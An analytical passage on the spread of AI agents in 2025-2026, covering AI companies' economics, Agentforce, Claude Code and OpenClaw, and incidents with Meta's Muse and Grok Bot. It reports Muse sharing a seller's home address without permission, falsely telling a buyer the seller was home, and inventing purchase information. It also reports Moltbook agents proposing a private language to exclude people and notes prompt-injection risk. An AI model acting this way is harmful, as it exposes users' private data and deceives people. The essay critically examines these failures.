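Kantrowitz's column also left out price. On 23 July 2025 he had debated the industry's economics with Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At. The notes to Big Technology Podcast's *Are AI's Economics Unsustainable?* list OpenAI's spending, the economics of ChatGPT and whether the boom was a bubble as topics. Zitron was still as critical a year later, arguing in Newcomer Podcast's *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) that AI yielded no real return and that Altman and Amodei had hidden its true cost behind subscription prices.

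Kantrowitz raised a version of the pricing complaint with Amodei a week after the debate with Zitron. In the transcript of Big Technology Podcast (2025), he described a developer who paid Anthropic $200 a month for usage that would have cost $6,000 through its API, where customers pay per token. Amodei answered that Anthropic had not fully understood how much usage people could get from the subscription and had since tightened the limits. He denied that it was losing money. The $6,000 is Anthropic's list price, not its cost, so the example cannot prove a subsidy.

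Cost may be another reason individuals found AI rewarding sooner. A developer with a flat subscription could let an agent try the same job five times at no extra charge, while a company building its own agent through the API paid for every attempt. The company could therefore find its agent a doubtful investment even if it made no more mistakes than the developer's. If Zitron is right about costs, individuals will lose some of this advantage as prices rise.

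Amodei's broader defence was that each model is profitable even while the company loses money. He gave an example with invented figures, in which each model brings in twice what it cost to train. A company spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. But the company also spends $1 billion on the next model in 2024, so it loses $800 million that year. The new model brings in $2 billion in 2025, but the company spends $10 billion on its successor and loses $8 billion.

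The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that customers will spend ten times as much each year, which Zitron denies. If the $10 billion model earned only $6 billion before a rival replaced it, the lab would lose more on that model than it had made on all the others. Amodei acknowledged that the models might stop improving, in which case the industry would have made one very expensive mistake but would still have a viable business in the models it already had.

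Customers were spending more in 2025. In its profile of Amodei, Big Technology reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $1.4 billion in March to nearly $4.5 billion in July. Most of it came from companies that built Anthropic's models into their own products. Revenue on this scale strongly suggests that businesses saw some value in AI. It is weaker evidence that they earned a return, because a startup can spend its investors' money on AI for years before anybody asks for a profit.

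Amodei thought business use would outgrow consumer use. If a model improved from the level of an undergraduate in biochemistry to that of a graduate student, he told Kantrowitz, perhaps 1 per cent of consumers would care, but a drug company such as Pfizer might pay ten times as much. This implies that the large organisations Kantrowitz found slowest to use the models have the most to gain from better ones. However, Amodei's definition of business also included startups, developers and "power users", many of whom are the empowered individuals Kantrowitz described in his column.

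Altman turned to the same market later. He told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had put consumers first partly because earlier models were not robust or skilled enough for most company work. At a lunch for editors in New York that month, he said that selling to businesses would be a priority in 2026 and that the obstacle was now applying the models, not training them. Kantrowitz (2025) reported the lunch remarks in *Enterprise Will Be a Top OpenAI Priority In 2026*, citing several people who knew of the discussion, and noted that Anthropic led the market. If Altman was right, companies were waiting for better products around the models, and a smarter model alone would not make the supplier project easy.

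### Agentforce

Salesforce had set out to supply such a product, and Benioff had promised a revolution in digital labor. Kantrowitz has published little about Agentforce, so the evidence for this case comes mainly from other people's reporting and Salesforce's disclosures.

About a year after the launch, 12,000 of Salesforce's 150,000 customers, or 8 per cent, had adopted Agentforce, according to ITPro's *Salesforce could become the king of enterprise AI*. Salesforce had counted 5,000 deals in February 2025, so the product was growing, and 12,000 customers in a year would be a good result for many software companies. But Salesforce's customers already kept their customer records with it, which should have spared them some of the struggle over data. The adoption figure also doesn't measure how much work the agents finished without help.

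Benioff acknowledged the slow pace at Dreamforce, his company's conference in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he described a "bifurcation" between consumers, who had taken up chatbots quickly, and businesses, which had not, and said that innovation was outstripping adoption. Benioff assumed that the product was ready and that customers were slow to adopt it. Kantrowitz gave a similar account three months later but also blamed the technology's limits.

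Salesforce presented five satisfied customers on stage. One of them, PepsiCo, did not expect to finish introducing its agents until the end of 2026, according to Runtime's *Salesforce still dreaming about AI agents*. At the same conference, Salesforce forecast annual sales of $60 billion by 2030 and credited Agentforce with speeding up its growth. Its shares rose 5 per cent that day.

The most substantial results came from inside Salesforce. Agents were handling large numbers of customer-service inquiries, and the company was moving about 500 support employees to other roles and hiring fewer engineers, according to *Marc Benioff Archives*, a blog by the consultancy Tectonic. It was still recruiting salespeople to sell AI to other companies. Benioff played down the threat to jobs and called some of Amodei's warnings alarmist. The changes fit his view that agents would take over parts of jobs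 more readily than whole ones. They also show that a large company could get results from the top down, at least in customer service, where many questions are alike and an agent can pass the hard ones to a person. But Salesforce made the software, which gave it advantages over PepsiCo and an obvious reason to advertise the results.

In March 2026, Salesforce's *Applied AI* (2026) said that every vendor had an agent and every keynote promised them, but very few organisations had shipped them. This is persuasive because Salesforce is itself one of those vendors.

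## What changed when coding agents and personal agents spread in 2026?

A year after Altman's forecast, Cal Newport wrote that "none of that ended up happening" and that nobody knew how to build the digital employees the industry had promised for 2025. He made an exception for programming, where Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could handle multi-step jobs, but he said no company had produced their equivalent for other kinds of work. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

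Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the industry had been guilty of "overpredictions" and that people should speak of the decade of the agent, not the year. Newport took this as implicit agreement with the critic Gary Marcus, who had told him that language models would never fulfill the promises. But Marcus's view implies that better models will not help, while Karpathy's implies that they will help slowly, so an agent that failed at most jobs in 2025 could be useful for some of them in 2026.

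Kantrowitz's year-end episodes gave agents very different weight. He reviewed the year with Reed Albergotti, technology editor of Semafor, in Big Technology Podcast's *2025 In Review, 2026 Predictions*. The episode notes list topics from self-driving cars to love affairs with chatbots, but not agents. On 26 December, "AI agents start to work" came first among the forecasts that he and Roy discussed, according to Big Technology Podcast. The forecast seems to have been Roy's. On 20 March, in Big Technology Podcast's *OpenAI’s Superapp Ambitions, Jensen on Jobs, Bezos’s $100 Billion Automation Fund* (2026), Kantrowitz recalled that Roy had expected agents to reach the mainstream in 2026, and that he himself had been sceptical and promised to hold Roy to it. Roy works at Writer, which sells AI to companies, so he had seen more agents at work than Kantrowitz had but also had more reason to talk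 them up.

### From Claude Code to OpenClaw

The Friday edition of 9 January 2026 was titled "Claude Code's Shining Moment", though the product was not new. Boris Cherny created it at Anthropic, starting with a tool that told him what song he was listening to. Platformer reported that a fifth of the company's engineers started using the first version the day he released it internally. Cherny later told Kantrowitz that Claude Code took off because the models improved. He said growth became exponential around the release of new models in May 2025 and steepened again with the November and February releases.

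Another reason, according to Odd Lots' *Why the Tech World Is Going Crazy for Claude Code* (2026), is that Claude Code runs on the user's machine, where it can look through a whole project by itself, run commands and leave notes in a file for its next session.

If agents can write software cheaply, companies that sell software may suffer. On 28 January Kantrowitz interviewed Bret Taylor, who runs the customer-service agent company Sierra, on whether AI was killing software, and the Friday edition of 6 February dealt with a fall in software companies' shares. Investors had reason to worry, because many of these companies charge for each employee who uses the product, so a customer whose agents do the work of ten clerks needs ten fewer subscriptions. An agent could also move a customer's records to a cheaper rival, so fewer customers would stay just to avoid the trouble of switching. But share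 prices reflect what investors expect, so they can fall even if no customers have cancelled. Roy suggested in March that cheap software might mean fewer giant companies and many more medium-sized ones.

That winter also brought Moltbook, a social network modelled on Reddit, where 150,000 AI agents posted, voted and proposed a private language to keep people out. In *The Moltbook Uprising, NVIDIA’s OpenAI Pullback, Apple’s Conundrum*, Kantrowitz leaves open whether this was a preview of the singularity or elaborate role-play, but calls the site's security flaws "genuinely concerning". Role-play is more likely, since language models have learned from a lot of Reddit posts and science fiction. Either way, an agent that can open its owner's mail and also reads thousands of posts by strangers is an easy target for prompt injection.

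Levie returned on 20 February to talk about productivity, in an episode that also covered the agent OpenClaw. Users install OpenClaw on a spare computer or a virtual machine, connect it to a few services and let it control the machine. It remembers earlier tasks and keeps running when the user is away. In March, Kantrowitz told Roy that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called OpenClaw the most important thing since ChatGPT. OpenAI hired the team behind it.

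### The white flag

Kantrowitz conceded the bet with Roy on 20 March. "I am going to raise the white flag on this one," he said. AI that did real work had emerged faster than he expected, and he could hardly believe he was using it himself. He said it was "an unlock" to have Claude's chatbot, coding tools and Cowork in one desktop application with access to his browser.

His concession was limited. In the same conversation he argued that agents were valuable to businesses but that consumer AI was "clearly not working now", and pointed to Google's continued hold on search. Roy disagreed. He thought it was far too early to write off consumers, and he said companies would be terrified to let an agent loose on an employee's hard drive. Kantrowitz, who had been the sceptic three months earlier, replied that everything pointed to agents like OpenClaw and that he would go even further than Roy.

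A week later he had changed his mind about consumers. In Big Technology Podcast's *Why OpenAI Killed Sora, Did Apple Just Save Siri?, Meta’s Big Loss* (2026), he imagined an always-on assistant that could negotiate with an insurance company or monitor its owner's health. But he did not trust an agent with his Gmail, calendar and desktop, and he asked Roy whether people would ever get over that distrust. Roy was sure they would. Every evening at seven, Roy's own agent listed the emails he had not answered and drafted replies in his style, though he had not yet let it send any.

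By 20 May, when Cherny came to the studio, Kantrowitz was using Claude Code and Cowork every day and had "sort of enabled everything". In Big Technology Podcast's *Claude Code Head Boris Cherny* (2026), he compared using them to his first ride in a driverless Waymo. At first he read every permission request, as he had watched every turn in the car, but before long he was just pressing "approve". He was still careful with the results. When Cowork produced marketing material for his June summit, he went back and forth with it and checked the copy.

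His experience supports Roy's view that trust comes with use. But it is weak evidence that an agent is secure, because an agent that has never encountered a hidden instruction looks as safe as one that can resist it. A person who approves everything also gives up one of the few protections against such an attack.

### How far had coding agents come?

Cherny told Orosz (2026), in *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny*, that Claude Code was writing about 80 per cent of Anthropic's code by March. Anthropic said in an October securities filing that Claude accounted for more than 90 per cent of its code contributions in September. Cherny also told Kantrowitz that code output per engineer had grown by about 250 per cent since Claude Code arrived, while quality held steady. When he worked on productivity at Meta, a yearly gain of 1 to 3 per cent was a good result.

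The comparison makes Claude look better than it should because the amount of code does not measure productivity. Levie's figure for Box has the same problem. Finished jobs are better evidence. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how one engineer supervised Claude while it translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun, so this evidence also comes from inside the company, but anyone can run the translated version.

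Kantrowitz pressed Cherny on whether demand was as real as it looked. He quoted a Financial Times report that Amazon employees were giving AI tools pointless work to raise their usage scores, after the company set a target for more than 80 per cent of developers to use AI each week. Kantrowitz had checked this with an Amazon employee, who admitted to starting an hours-long automated job every day and deleting the output. Cherny doubted that such waste made up much of Claude Code's use, and said no single company was driving that use. His answer does not settle the question, because many customers could have the same bad incentive.

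In March Kantrowitz had cited figures that are harder to inflate this way. They came from Ramp, which makes software for managing company spending. Anthropic received 73 per cent of spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time, up from 40 per cent in December. Roy objected that Ramp's customers lean towards fashionable startups such as his own employer. But by October he and Kantrowitz were discussing a slowdown in downloads of Claude Code and decisions by Meta and Microsoft to cut back their plans for Claude.

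### Why code suits agents

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges for delivery twice. A coding agent can write a test that places such an order, then run it to confirm that it fails. It then changes the program and reruns the test, perhaps a dozen times in a few minutes, until the charge is correct. The agent can also use checks it doesn't have to write. A build, which turns the source code into a working program, fails if the parts do not fit together, and a linter flags suspicious lines. If the agent makes things worse, the programmer can restore an earlier version. Everything the agent needs, including the error messages, is text, which language models handle best.

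These advantages have limits. A program can pass every test and still be wrong if nobody thought to test an important case. Restoring an earlier version of a shop's software does not refund the customers that the faulty version overcharged. Translating Bun was an unusually favourable case because the old program already showed what the new one should do.

An agent gets much less help when it books a medical appointment. Suppose a patient asks it to book Dr Patel about a painful knee, and the clinic has two doctors of that name. The website will confirm an appointment with either, so the agent can't tell from the confirmation whether it chose the right one. The patient may discover only at the appointment three weeks later that this Dr Patel is a dermatologist. The patient can easily cancel, but the early appointment with the right doctor is gone. The website also lacked some of the information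 the agent needed, because only the patient knew which Dr Patel had treated the other knee.

A payment is all text: a name, an account number and an amount. But the bank's confirmation shows only that the money was sent, not that it went to the right person, and a mistaken payment may be impossible to reverse.

Cherny's travel shows the same difficulty. He asked Cowork to arrange a five-stop trip and check the plan against his email and calendar. It found two stops he had forgotten and some dates he had got wrong, and within an hour it had booked eight flights and five hotels. Cherny repeats this task with new models, and this was his best result so far. It goes well beyond what Weil promised for 2025. But one hotel, though booked successfully, was in the wrong area, and Cherny, not Cowork, noticed the mistake. He then had Cowork change the booking.

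Kantrowitz had a different complaint about Cowork. When he asked it to save a presentation as a PDF, it got stuck trying one tool after another before it apologised and produced the file. A listener had written to him that such behaviour was inherent in language models. Cherny answered that Claude Code used to get stuck in the same way but had improved as the models did. Cherny is probably right about the PDF, since an agent can easily check whether a file exists. His answer is less reassuring for tasks involving hotels and doctors, where the agent may have no way to find out that it was wrong.

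### Muse and Grok Bot

In September 2026, Meta introduced Muse, which The Information's *Meta Debuts New Agent ‘Muse,’ OpenAI’s Math Drama* (2026) called the company's first consumer AI agent. Reuters' *Meta Testing a 'Human Concierge' For Its New Personal AI Agent, Muse* (2026) said it was meant to send emails, shop and book travel for users. Muse was the kind of personal agent Kantrowitz had imagined in March, and it needed the access he had been unwilling to give.

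The first reviews were much better than Operator's. Tan (2026), in *I Gave My Life Over to Meta’s A.I. Agent*, a test for The New York Times, connected Muse to email and bank accounts for two weeks and found it the most useful AI app Tan had tried. Muse telephoned Tan's dental insurer, gave the member number, answered a security question, waited on hold and put Tan through to a person. This resembles Kantrowitz's example of an agent that deals with insurers, except that Tan still had to talk to the representative. Failure was also easy to detect and fix on this errand, because Muse could detect when somebody picked up and could have called again if the line had gone dead. Associated Press' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026) found that many other people were delighted to have agents reserve tables, plan trips and sort their mail.

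Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, had a worse experience after listing a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and turning Muse on. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), relaying a report in the Guardian, describes how Muse agreed a price with a buyer named Usman and sent him Robb's address in Toronto. Usman arrived with his wife and daughter and messaged that he was outside. Muse replied, "yep I'm here!" Nobody came out, and Usman gave up after twenty minutes. Robb, who knew nothing about the arrangement, said he had entered his address as the pickup point but had never allowed Muse to give it to buyers.

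*This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) noted that Meta was investigating and that Muse might have acted on permission it already had. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) used the case to raise the question of how much access agents should have. Tighter access would have protected Robb's address, but it would not have stopped Muse from telling Usman that Robb was at home. Muse had no way to check where Robb was, and it wrote what a seller would normally write. No error message followed, and the disclosure of the address could not be undone.

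Grok Bot, Elon Musk's rival agent, failed in a different way. After Shane Mac, a chief executive, connected it to his bank account, his balances and spending appeared in his company's Slack, where employees could read them. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, traced the leak to agents that shared one cloud computer. Judging every action of his own agent correctly would not have been enough to protect Mac's privacy, because the fault lay in how the agents were kept apart.

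Kantrowitz and Roy discussed Mac's case on 9 October, along with one in which Muse booked the wrong doctor, according to the notes to Big Technology Podcast (2026). Two months later, the booking service Zocdoc partly addressed the problem. *Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta's Muse* (Pennic, 2026) reported that Muse could now make confirmed appointments with more than 200,000 verified providers through a direct connection to Zocdoc's software. The agent no longer has to navigate a clinic's website, and it can check how much of a bill the patient must pay before insurance starts. It can still book the wrong doctor if two share a name and the patient has not said which one.

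Nobody outside Meta can say how often Muse fails. The Guardian reported 3 million downloads by late September, and a few bad cases among so many users would be compatible with a very low error rate. But Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) cites internal posts in which worried Meta employees described Muse getting into encrypted messages, inventing information about purchases and sending users chats that seemed to belong to other people. These reports carry more weight than one reviewer's bad experience because the employees had no obvious reason to make their product look worse.

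TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* (2026) reports that Meta also had human contractors make some of Muse's calls in an experiment on half of its employees, and that one call ended with a racist remark. A person can help with a call that the software can't manage, but then a stranger hears the customer's private business. Human help also makes it harder to judge the agent by its successful errands.

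### Pichai, Mollick and the missing gains

On 20 October Kantrowitz interviewed Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about agents and other subjects, and three days later he discussed Google's plans for a unified assistant with Roy. Google has an advantage over Meta because it already has the contents of Kantrowitz's Gmail and calendar, two of the three things he would not entrust to an agent in March. Google would need only his permission to act on that data, though Roy's unsent emails suggest that this is still a lot to ask.

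Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, came on the podcast on 28 October to explain why such rapid advances in AI had not produced large productivity gains across the economy. He argued that companies must fundamentally rethink how they operate, and that people were nonetheless underestimating AI's effect. Cherny had made a similar case in May, citing a 1990s article on why companies that bought computers saw so little benefit. According to the article, a computer achieves little while everybody still uses the filing cabinet, and firms gained only when they reorganised their work around the computer.

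The comparison makes the delay understandable, but it could justify a delay of any length. If Mollick and Cherny are right, companies that have reorganised around agents should already be pulling ahead of similar companies that merely bought them. Anthropic's engineers are a poor test of this because they build the tool and work in the field it suits best, so an insurer or a hospital group would be a better one.
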